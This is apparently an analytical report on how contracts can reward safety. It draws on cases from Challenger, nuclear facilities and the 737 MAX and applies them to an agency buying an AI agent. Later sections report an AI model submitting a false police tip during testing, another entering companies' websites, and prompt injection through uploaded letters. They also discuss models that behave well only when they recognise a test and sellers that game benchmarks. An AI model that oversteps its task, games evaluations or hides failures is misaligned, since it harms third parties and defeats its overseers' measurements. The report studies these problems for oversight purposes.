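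Conditions at Thiokol's Utah plant fit that description. A 1984 NASA survey found 23 breaches of the contract's quality requirements, 15 of which earlier surveys had already reported. The 1985 survey found 33, but far fewer were repeats. After the Challenger accident, a joint review of the failed motor listed 2,075 possible quality problems. It found no evidence that poor controls had contributed to the accident, which was caused by a bad design. The plant's record therefore supports GAO's argument about leverage but does not explain the accident.

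The January 1986 plan for a second supplier would have put little pressure on Thiokol. It guaranteed Thiokol at least half of a later order and required the new supplier to pay its own qualification costs, which NASA had paid for Thiokol. Four interested firms estimated that qualifying would cost $52 million to $101 million.

After the accident, NASA returned to an award fee so it could change what it rewarded from one period to the next. GAO's *Follow-up Evaluation of NASA's Solid Rocket Motor Procurement* (1989) found that safety, reliability, maintainability and quality determined 20 percent of the fee for February to July 1988 and were to determine 30 percent in the next period. Motor quality improved, with new defects falling from 725 in the first set of redesigned motors to 484 in the third. But Thiokol had also expanded its quality staff from 329 to 549 by March 1988, only a month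 into the first period in which quality counted towards the fee, and the government had sent more inspectors. The fee may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the extra staff and inspectors.

Safety inside the plant improved less. In May 1987 a flash occurred while workers were pulling the core out of a missile motor that Thiokol was building for the Air Force. The company agreed to have workers do the job by remote control. In December another motor exploded during the same operation and killed five employees, who were working inside the building instead of at the remote location. Air Force investigators found that Thiokol had installed the remote controls piecemeal and had only partly completed the video system. They could not determine exactly what caused the explosion.

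NASA's board rated Thiokol "better than standard" on safety and quality for the first half of 1988, although NASA's own director of plant safety called the company's industrial safety "poor" during the board's deliberations. The director's opinion helped keep Thiokol from receiving the maximum fee, but industrial safety was only part of one of the five topics the board considered under this heading. If the five counted equally, industrial safety could have affected at most 4 percent of the fee. An AI buyer that combines robustness, accuracy, documentation and responsiveness into one "quality" score would similarly reduce the effect of a serious failure in any one of them.

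In 1989 NASA was planning to buy another 142 motors from Thiokol, without competition, for $2.3 billion. SpaceNews reported that the company's successors were still supplying motors under a contract that ran to September 2010, when NASA planned to retire the shuttle.

### From launch preparation to Columbia

NASA paid another contractor to prepare shuttles for launch. The House committee found that the contract's incentive fee could reach 14 percent of its value, while the award fee that covered the contractor's safety record could reach only 1 percent. This slightly overstates the imbalance, because the incentive fee also depended on safe launches and landings. Staff were working strings of 11- and 12-hour days before the accident, and fatigue contributed to a dangerous incident on the flight before Challenger's last. Overtime raises costs, so the drive to fly more often explains the long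 hours better than the reward for saving money does.

In 1996 NASA combined this work with many other tasks in the Space Flight Operations Contract, which it gave to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. Rockwell's share later passed to Boeing. Having learned from the earlier contracts, NASA required the company to pass a series of safety gates before it could receive any performance fee, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report on the loss of a second shuttle and its crew. The company also kept 35 percent of any cost savings, and NASA took the rest.

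The contract gave the company little direct reason to rush launches. The parties had based the price on seven flights a year, and when only four took place in fiscal year 1999, the adjustment was about $61 million on a contract worth $8.75 billion, according to SpaceNews.

Columbia broke up because insulating foam from its fuel tank had punched a hole in its wing during launch. A different contract covered the tank. The board blamed budget limits, schedule pressure and NASA's culture as well as the foam, and it did not name the operations contract's fee as a cause. But it criticised how much NASA had come to rely on contractors while its own ability to check their work shrank. NASA had also come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter, and a fee that depends on safety conditions does not protect against a hazard the buyer has already decided to accept.

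The board found that in 2001 the Kennedy Space Center split its definition of stray debris left in a shuttle into two categories, one of them much more permissive than the industry's standard. This should worry anyone who pays contractors by a safety measure, because someone can loosen a definition to raise the score without improving safety, which is a form of metric gaming. The board's finding does not show that anyone loosened this definition to earn a fee.

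NASA's current award-fee rules, set out in the amended *Types of Contracts (1997)*, allow much harsher treatment than Thiokol received. If a contractor's act or omission leads to a death, a failed mission or at least $1 million of damage, NASA may rate the whole period unsatisfactory and pay no award fee for it, regardless of the contractor's other work. NASA may do the same for a wilful or repeated violation of workplace safety law. When the contractor is building a product, NASA also removes that period's money from the total pool, so the contractor cannot earn it back with a good final evaluation.

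In most cases, these rules still apply only after serious harm. In the summer of 1988, Thiokol's workers connected high-pressure lines to the wrong side of test equipment twice in less than two weeks. Neither mistake caused $1 million of damage, so neither would have reached that threshold, although the second showed that the company had not dealt with the cause of the first.

### Cutting the fee by degree of failure

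The Energy Department, whose contractors run the US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, uses a graded penalty that can apply before anyone is hurt. Officials first decide how much fee the contractor has earned for the period. The department's clause, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives (2024)*, then lets them reduce that amount for a failure in safety, health, environmental protection or security. The last column applies the penalty bands to the benefits agency's AI seller, assuming it earned $900,000 in a half-year.

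| Degree | Examples of safety failures | Reduction in earned fee | From $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Death or serious injury, or a breach that could reasonably be expected to cause one; no approved safety management system | 26 to 100 percent | $234,000 to $900,000 |
| Second | Failure to follow the approved system; a near miss that could have led to a federal accident investigation | 11 to 26 percent | $99,000 to $234,000 |
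| Third | Failure to correct known problems; failure to notify the department of an event when the contract requires it | Up to 11 percent | Up to $99,000 |

A contractor can thus lose its whole fee for a breach that injured nobody, so the penalty can apply before a rare disaster occurs. The clause also states that rewards for speed or low cost must never compromise safety. The fee reductions, rather than this statement, create the incentive, because they apply to any fee the contractor earned, including fee earned for speed.

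The contracting officer sets the reduction without needing the contractor's agreement. The officer must consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had over the event and whether it found the problem itself. These factors can bring the reduction below the normal band, so the bands limit the officer's discretion less than they seem to. The total reduction cannot exceed the fee earned for the period, however much damage the failure caused.

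### Los Alamos and Y-12

The department used an earlier version of this clause against the operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from the laboratory burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. The department's investigators traced the rupture to a chemical reaction in the drum, which workers had packed with a wheat-based cat litter. The repository stayed closed for almost three years.

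The operator, a consortium that included the University of California and the engineering firm Bechtel, received only about $6 million in fees for that year, roughly a tenth of what it could have earned. In proportion to the fee, this penalty was far heavier than Thiokol's, and the department could impose it without a lawsuit. It was still much smaller than the cost of the accident, which was hundreds of millions of dollars. The department later put the contract up for competition, and a new consortium took over in 2018, but the University of California was a partner in that one too.

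Officials had given contractors high marks for security at Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that stores highly enriched uranium, before a break-in exposed serious failures. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the wall of the uranium store. The Energy Department's inspector general found broken cameras, guards who had grown used to false alarms, and a slow response. Afterwards the department withheld roughly $12 million from the company that ran the plant, and the firm that supplied the guards lost its contract.

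Officials could have cut the fee for the broken cameras months earlier, but they had come to rely on the contractors' own assurances. The weakness was this lack of checking, not the size of the penalty. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it let its AI seller report on its own security and checked only that the reports arrived.

### Ratings that change insurance premiums

In commercial nuclear power, expert judgment can have financial consequences before anything goes wrong. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other utilities, to watch the operators at work for a couple of weeks. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grade when setting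 premiums.

The people who judge the plant understand it well and, unlike the officials who set award fees, have a financial reason to be strict. The utilities jointly own the insurer, so they all share the cost of an accident at one plant, and public alarm after an accident could close the others.

The premium discount probably puts less pressure on utilities than their reputation among peers does. The discount is small compared with what a utility loses when a reactor stands idle, while INPO announces its grades to a gathering of the industry's chief executives, who care how they compare with one another. INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner had not fixed the problems. Early in 1988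 INPO sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left.

Plants have become much more reliable since INPO's early years, but regulation, technology and ownership changed over the same period. INPO keeps its grades confidential, which encourages plant staff to be frank but prevents outsiders from testing whether higher premiums lead to safer plants. The safety effect of linking premiums to grades is therefore an inference, although the link itself is well established.

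### Making a penalty believable

| Case | When the money moved | Who judged | Amount at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiokol | After seven deaths | NASA, in a negotiation | $10 million, or 12 percent of the original maximum fee, plus the lost fee on redesign |
| United Space Alliance | Before any performance fee, if it failed a safety gate | NASA | All performance fees |
| Los Alamos | After the release | Energy Department officials | About nine-tenths of a year's fee |
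| Y-12 | After the break-in | Energy Department officials | Roughly $12 million |
| Nuclear plants | Before an accident | Industry experts, then the insurer | Part of the insurance premium |

Official investigations established what went wrong in the four government cases, but none measured whether a different fee would have prevented it. The harshest penalty fell on Los Alamos, where the government owned the laboratory and other organisations were willing to take it over. NASA also came to see public ownership as a way to preserve its choice of contractors. For its next rocket motor, it planned to own the factory or be able to transfer it, and to require the contractor to hand over technical data and help potential competitors learn the process. GAO warned that this would not guarantee competition, because NASA already owned the factory that made the shuttle's fuel tanks and still bought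 them from the same company without seeking other bids.

A benefits agency that has built its work around one AI agent could become as dependent as NASA was. It can threaten to suspend the service after a serious failure, but the seller will take the threat less seriously if a suspension would leave claimants unpaid. The agency could keep its own case records, test files and connections to other systems in a form that a second seller can use, and pay that seller to stay ready to take over. If this readiness cost $500,000 a year, it would use up a quarter of the $2 million performance fee, but spending the money this way could easily improve safety more than adding it to the bonus.

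## Can a contract reward bad news instead of punishing it?

A buyer can deduct money only for failures it learns about, and often only the seller knows about them. Suppose the benefits agency deducts $40,000 from its seller's fee each time the AI agent follows a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter. The seller holds the logs in which these incidents would appear. It can avoid the deduction by preventing the incidents, which takes months of engineering, or by leaving them out of its monthly report.

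### Preventing incidents and hiding them

A small model shows how the two responses interact. Without extra effort by the seller, 20 incidents occur each year. Preventing the first costs the seller $5,000, the second $10,000, and so on. After an incident, the seller learns the cost of hiding it, including the effort of the cover-up and the risk of getting caught. This cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum Z, here $80,000. The seller hides the incident if hiding it costs less than the deduction P.

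For a deduction no larger than Z, the seller reports a share 1 − P/Z of incidents, and an incident costs it on average

P − P²/(2Z)

The seller keeps preventing incidents until preventing the next one would cost more than this average. The last column of the table adds the assumption that each hidden incident leads to one more, because the agency has no chance to block the same attack.

| Deduction per reported incident | Incidents | Incidents reported | Total, if each hidden incident causes another |
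|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| $20,000 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 20.6 |
| $40,000 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| $60,000 | 12.5 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| $80,000 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| $120,000 | 12 | 0 | 24 |

Raising the deduction from $40,000 to $80,000 eliminates all seven remaining reports but prevents only two incidents. An agency that looked only at the reports would therefore think it had solved the problem. Raising the deduction further has no effect, because the seller is already hiding everything.

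In the last column, every deduction leads to more harm than no deduction. That result depends on how useful the reports are. If each hidden incident caused fewer than 0.8 others, a small deduction would still help. The model also assumes a seller who cares only about money, but many engineers would report a serious failure whatever it cost their employer.

### China's death ceilings

China's government ran into this problem on a much larger scale. *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), an American Economic Association interview with the economist Raymond Fisman, describes a programme that China began in 2004 after years of worsening accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces. Each province received yearly limits for different kinds of accidental death, and officials who exceeded them hurt their chances of promotion.

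Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared reported deaths with these ceilings in a 2017 paper. Accidents depend partly on luck, so a province aiming for its ceiling should land slightly above it about as often as slightly below. Instead, far fewer death counts fell just above the ceiling than just below it, in every category of death. Officials could have produced some of this gap honestly by, for example, closing dangerous mines when the count neared the ceiling. But nobody can control accidents precisely enough to stop at an exact number year after year, so Fisman and Wang read the gap as a sign of manipulation.

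The gap does not show how many deaths officials hid or whether the programme also saved lives. Provinces that extended the incentives to city officials reported larger falls in deaths. The extra incentives may have made workplaces safer, but they also gave more people a reason to hide deaths. Safer workplaces and hidden deaths would look the same in the reported figures.

A drawback of the all-or-nothing fee recommended in Levin's theory is that one report can cost the seller the whole fee. If the agency paid $1 million for each half-year with no more than five reported incidents, the sixth report would cost the seller $1 million. A fixed deduction for each reported incident would at least avoid that jump.

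### Bonuses for low injury rates

Some employers give workers prizes or bonuses when few of them report injuries. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses employers' injury records to decide where to enforce the law, so missing reports can lead it to inspect the wrong workplaces. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) distinguishes these rate-based programmes from behaviour-based ones, which reward workers for actions such as suggesting safety improvements. GAO estimated that 22 percent of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes and 14 percent had behaviour-based ones, according to ECRI's summary, *GAO Report* (2012).

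The evidence that these bonuses suppress reports is weaker than their reputation suggests. GAO found six studies of safety incentive programmes, but only two examined reporting, and neither found a relationship between the programmes and reporting. The concern came mainly from GAO's interviews with 50 experts, some of whom thought rate-based programmes might discourage reporting (Insurance Journal, *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?*, 2012). The lawyers Downs and Conn write that David Michaels, then head of OSHA, also strongly disapproved of prizes for not reporting injuries and of bonuses for managers who lowered injury rates.

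Two studies are too few to settle the question, and unreported injuries are hard to count. An injury is harder to hide than a line in a computer log because the worker may need medical care. The incentive to hide incidents could therefore matter more for the AI seller than for a factory.

### Low injury rates and major accidents

A buyer can also receive accurate reports about the wrong hazard. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the site's low injury rate gave BP a misleading picture of its safety. The rate mostly reflected accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow with flammable liquid. The site's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50 percent and safety 10 percent, and the injury rate was the only safety measure. The board also found that managers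 did not encourage staff to report bad news.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. On the day of the explosion, visiting managers had congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. The company later told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its incident statistics, and it paid executives about two-thirds of their maximum safety bonus. One of the measures behind the bonus counted a death as one incident, the same as a cut that needed stitches. After public criticism, the executives donated the money to a fund for the victims' families.

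Neither case shows that bonuses led people to hide injuries. The injury rates may have been accurate, which makes these cases examples of the multitasking problem. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake by combining disastrous errors with wrongly worded letters, which are common and mostly harmless, into a single incident rate. A seller could halve that rate without doing anything about hostile inputs.

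### A discount that made an honest finding expensive

With the 737 MAX, Boeing stood to lose money over a finding about the aircraft itself, before any accident. Boeing was developing the MAX as a new version of an aircraft that airlines already flew, and it promised that pilots could switch without training in a flight simulator. Under a 2011 contract, Southwest Airlines would pay $1 million less for each aircraft if pilots needed that training, Courthouse News reported. The total at stake was up to $400 million, according to CBS News.

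The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a failed sensor set it off, and 346 people died. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had played down the fact that MCAS was a new system when presenting it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides what training pilots need. Boeing did this to avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training, according to the report. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* recounts that Boeing also learned during development that pilots might not diagnose a malfunction quickly, but changed neither the design nor the training in response.

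Southwest had good reason to want the discount, because simulator training is expensive and takes pilots away from work. But the discount gave Boeing a financial stake in a safety question on which it also supplied most of the evidence. If Boeing's engineers had concluded that pilots needed a simulator, reporting it would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

The influence of this one clause is harder to judge. Boeing would have had a strong reason to avoid simulator training even without the Southwest discount, because it was competing with the Airbus A320neo for every airline's business and cheap training was one of its main selling points. Boeing also stood to lose far more from a crash than from the discount. In January 2020, it estimated that grounding the aircraft would cost more than $18 billion. But the discount was a known sum, while a crash probably seemed remote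 to the people making the decisions.

An AI contract can easily contain a similar clause. The benefits agency might agree to pay less if caseworkers have to check every disability claim by hand. The seller's own tests would be the best evidence of whether they do, so the seller would lose money by reporting bad results candidly. The agency could reduce this conflict by having someone else run the tests. It could also set a small discount if the seller reports the problem before launch and a much larger one if the agency discovers it afterwards.

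### Making disclosure cheaper than concealment

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the logic of such a two-part penalty in 1994. Let F be the deduction for an incident the seller reports, G the penalty for one it conceals, and q the chance that the agency discovers a concealed one. If covering up is otherwise free, a seller who cares only about money reports when

F ≤ q·G

If the agency would discover one in ten hidden incidents, a $40,000 deduction requires a concealment penalty of at least $400,000. If it would discover only one in a hundred, the deduction can be no more than $20,000, even if the penalty for concealment is the whole $2 million fee. A buyer who can rarely detect concealment therefore has to keep the deductions for incidents small.

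This leniency doesn't have to weaken prevention. Suppose that, in the earlier model, checks and penalties raise the cost of hiding any incident to at least $40,000. With a $40,000 deduction, the seller would then prevent eight incidents and report the other 12. Previously, an $80,000 deduction also prevented eight incidents, but the agency heard about none of the other 12.

The Energy Department's penalty clause for its contractors comes close to reversing this order. An accident can cost a contractor between 26 and 100 percent of its fee, while failing to notify the department costs at most about 10 percent. Suppose a contractor has earned a $900,000 fee and an accident would cost it half. If it hides the accident and the department finds out, it loses that half plus at most about $90,000 more. On the fee alone, hiding the accident would pay if the chance of discovery were below about 83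 percent. The real incentive to conceal is weaker, because officials can reduce the penalty for a contractor that finds its own problem, and lying to the government is a crime.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law requiring air traffic controllers to report safety incidents. It made failure to report an offence, but kept reports confidential and protected those who reported from punishment in most cases. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. An increase that large surely reflects more reporting, not sixty times more danger. The law introduced the duty, protection and confidentiality together, so the figures don't show which of them mattered most. They also don't show whether flying became safer.

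The US Environmental Protection Agency has a similar policy for companies. It waives most of the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation itself, discloses it promptly and fixes it, but it can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that plants were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them and if they were protected from prosecution. So protection seems to work best when companies also face a real risk of being caught.

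Companies can also use such a policy to confess selectively. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor, often record-keeping failures. An AI seller could report dozens of formatting errors to look candid while saying nothing about a successful attack. The agency could limit protection to the particular incidents the seller discloses, so that reporting minor ones earns no leniency for a serious one left out.

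### Confidential reports from individuals

Engineers often know about a failure before their company decides whether to disclose it. In American aviation, pilots and other staff can send confidential reports to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally does not fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days, although this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, removes names before sharing what it learns.

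The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, and the FAA and airlines have used them to find hazards such as confusing procedures and similar-sounding flight names. Aviation became much safer over the same decades, but better aircraft, training and radar all contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reporting system. The reports are also a poor measure of how often incidents happen, because a pilot who expects air traffic control to notice a mistake has more reason to file a report than one whose mistake nobody saw.

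Protection can also shield people who do not deserve it. After the 737 MAX crashes, the Senate Commerce Committee investigated aviation safety and devoted part of its report to whistleblowers' allegations of abuse in a related FAA programme for airline employees. Limiting protection to honest mistakes makes it harder to abuse, but someone then has to decide which mistakes were honest.

The benefits agency could require its seller to let engineers report problems to an outside body without asking their managers first, and to accept a penalty if it retaliates against them. This would raise q in the formula above, because a manager could hide an incident only if everyone who had seen the logs kept quiet. It would work less well in a small team, where managers could easily guess who had reported.

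### Paying outsiders to find faults

Software companies have long paid bounties to outsiders who find security flaws, which gives people a reason to look for bad news. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner studied the bounty programmes for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Each had cost a little under $600,000 over three years, roughly the cost of employing one full-time security researcher. The bounties accounted for about 28 percent of the flaws fixed in released versions of Chrome and 24 percent of those in Firefox. Some of the finders might have reported the flaws without being paid, but the bounties still look like good value.

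Bounties can also uncover weaknesses in AI systems. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past filters meant to stop a Claude model from answering dangerous questions about chemical weapons. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. A bounty like this can show that a weakness exists, but a week without a successful attack would be little evidence of how many remain.

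Suppose the agency set aside $200,000 and paid $5,000 to anyone who could make a test copy of its AI agent obey a new kind of hidden instruction. That would pay for up to 40 reports. The agency could also deduct the bounties from the seller's fee, which would give the seller a reason to find and fix faults before outsiders did. But the seller would also gain by disputing valid reports or limiting what outsiders could test, so the seller should not decide which reports deserve payment.

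Finders can cheat too. One person can describe a single weakness in 20 ways and claim 20 bounties, and an employee of the seller can tell a friend outside about a fault so that the friend can claim the bounty. AI has also made worthless reports easy to produce. In January 2026 the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced the end of their bounty programme after receiving a large number of such reports. If the agency pays only once for each underlying fault, and only after someone has reproduced it, it avoids paying for duplicates and false claims, though it still has to pay for the checking.

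A company can use a bounty to hide bad news. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme for promising to stay silent. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. A buyer who relies on a seller's bounty programme therefore needs to see the reports, including any that came with a demand for secrecy.

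### The false tip in Philadelphia

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which its models had acted in unintended ways on real websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip suggesting it had seen someone near the scene. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026).

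| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The dates above come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which notes that Anthropic itself gave October 8 as the day it informed the police. Whichever date is right, the company took at least 72 days to discover the tip and no more than ten to disclose it.

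A typical duty to report incidents within a fixed time of discovery, like those in government AI contracts, would have applied only to those last days. Such a duty can even discourage monitoring, because a seller who doesn't look for incidents has none to report. A buyer could instead count the days from the incident. But if the deduction grows every day, a seller who finds a two-month-old incident gains more by hiding it than one who finds a recent incident. The benefits agency could avoid this by capping the deduction for late discovery well below the penalty for concealment, and by paying separately for the staff and software that search the logs.

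The test affected the city's police, although the city was not buying anything from Anthropic in it. A contract that required reports only about the buyer's own service would not have covered the incident, even though every customer using the same model had reason to know about it. The agency could ask its seller to report serious incidents involving the same model wherever they occurred. The seller might have to withhold some details, as Anthropic did when it declined to name the organisations involved to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact as minimal.

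The disclosure brought Anthropic a good deal of criticism. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that examines AI systems, told TechCrunch it was encouraging that the company had disclosed more incidents voluntarily, but that the case showed the need for independent verification. Bot Mutiny also reports that Google, by contrast, did not disclose that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites during a security test in May until the Wall Street Journal approached it. An agency that chose the seller with the fewest published incidents would favour companies that look less carefully or say less. It would do better to ask each bidder to describe its five most serious recent incidents, including how it discovered each one and how long that took, and to disqualify any bidder that it later finds left one out.

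## How well can alignment and robustness be measured in 2026?

Incident reports cover only failures that have already happened. To reward safety before anything goes wrong, a buyer needs a measure that stays informative once the seller's income depends on it. Buyers in 2026 can use six kinds of evidence, but a seller can make each of them look better without making its system safer.

| Evidence | How someone produces it | How a seller could improve it cheaply |
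|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results | Train on the test, or on close copies of it |
| Attack success rate | Try a set of attacks and count how many work | Block only the known attacks |
| Behavioural audit | Put the model in realistic situations, often simulated, and examine what it does | Supply a model that behaves well when it recognises a test |
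| Incident count | Search records of real use for harmful actions | Search less thoroughly |
| Interpretability evidence | Examine the model's internal activity while it works | Choose which measurements to report |
| Safety case | Write a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use | Leave out awkward evidence |

Testers have less experience measuring models' alignment than their abilities. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes alignment tests as "still nascent". Testing alignment requires finding out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, which is harder than finding out whether it could.

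### What a clean record proves

Serious failures are rare, so a test may find none simply because it was short. If a system fails on each case independently with probability p, it gets through n cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce such a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**

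The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table shows how long the benefits agency would take to collect the cases from its 200,000 claims a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 years |

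A clean-record test often fails sellers whose systems are safer than required. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the agency checks 30,000 cases, a system twice as safe as the limit passes only 22 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a system must be about 28 times safer than the limit. The agency could allow one failure, but it would then need about 47,000 cases, and the system twice as safe as the limit would still pass only 32 percent of the time. This assumes the auditors notice every failure. If they miss half, the agency needs 60,000 clean cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

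The calculation assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of the ones the system will meet. Attackers choose their letters deliberately, so a clean record on random inputs is evidence about accidents but not about attacks. Suppose one in 100,000 possible wordings of a hidden instruction works on the AI agent. A test with 30,000 random wordings would find none that work about 74 percent of the time, and an attacker who found one could put it in every letter. Attackers can also automate the search. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a technique that automatically generates attacks that work broadly against the best-defended systems.

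The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the seller updates the model every month, the agency sees about 16,700 claims per version, and even a month with no failures only rules out failure rates above roughly 1 in 5,600. The agency might reasonably count some evidence from the previous version if the change was small. But nobody has a formula for how much to count, and the agency would be relying on the seller to say whether the change was small.

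### Do safety scores measure safety?

Larger and better-trained models score higher on most tests, including many that their designers present as safety tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

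| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

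A bonus for the ETHICS score would mostly pay the seller for building its next model, which it was going to do anyway. A more capable model can be safer in some respects, such as misunderstanding fewer letters, but the agency's accuracy fee already pays for that. A bonus for resisting sycophancy would at least pay for work that isn't part of the seller's ordinary progress. However, Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

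Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, checked whether one safety benchmark could stand in for another. They ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the four, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of AI agents at work and has it label each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe catches all of them, is right 52.7 percent of the time, and scores

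2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

This was higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models with valid results. A seller paid by this score could earn a respectable amount with a system that flagged every letter.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, gives models harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored highest of 18 models, at 0.89. An agency that chose its supplier by AgentHarm alone would have picked it. But the same model resisted only 32 percent of the attacks on InjecAgent, which tests the agency's concern about instructions hidden in material the model reads.

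Attack success rates depend just as heavily on the choice of attacks. When Wang and colleagues tried one published method of disguising harmful requests, 11 of 22 models refused every request. When they averaged the results over three such methods, no model had a perfect score. A clause that pays for "an attack success rate below 1 percent" therefore means little unless it specifies who chooses the attacks.

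The study also found that some scores capture more than ability. After adjusting for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with results on the disguised-request test. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so they should agree, but they used different tasks and scoring. Models of similar ability from different developers also had different safety scores, so what a developer does seems to matter. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and newer models have replaced those they tested. The rankings are therefore of little use now, but the flaws in the scoring rules do not depend on which models were tested.

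### Tuning to published tests

The best-documented case of sellers adjusting to a public measure is Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures popularity, not safety, but sellers care about it because it influences customers and the press. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

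Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if the versions are identical, because each score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got 1,052 and 1,069 points, with four other models ranked in between. Arena, the company behind the site, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise, and that every company could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Arena is right about the noise, but a seller exploits that noise by choosing its best result. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what those margins imply, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average.

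Sellers can also train their models for the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent lifted its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, although they disclosed this and published their methods. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

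Arena has since changed its rules. The April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several versions privately. But if Arena tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is a good remedy for lucky scores because the new votes played no part in choosing the winning version. A company that wants an early listing must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Neither rule stops a company from training its models to please Arena's voters.

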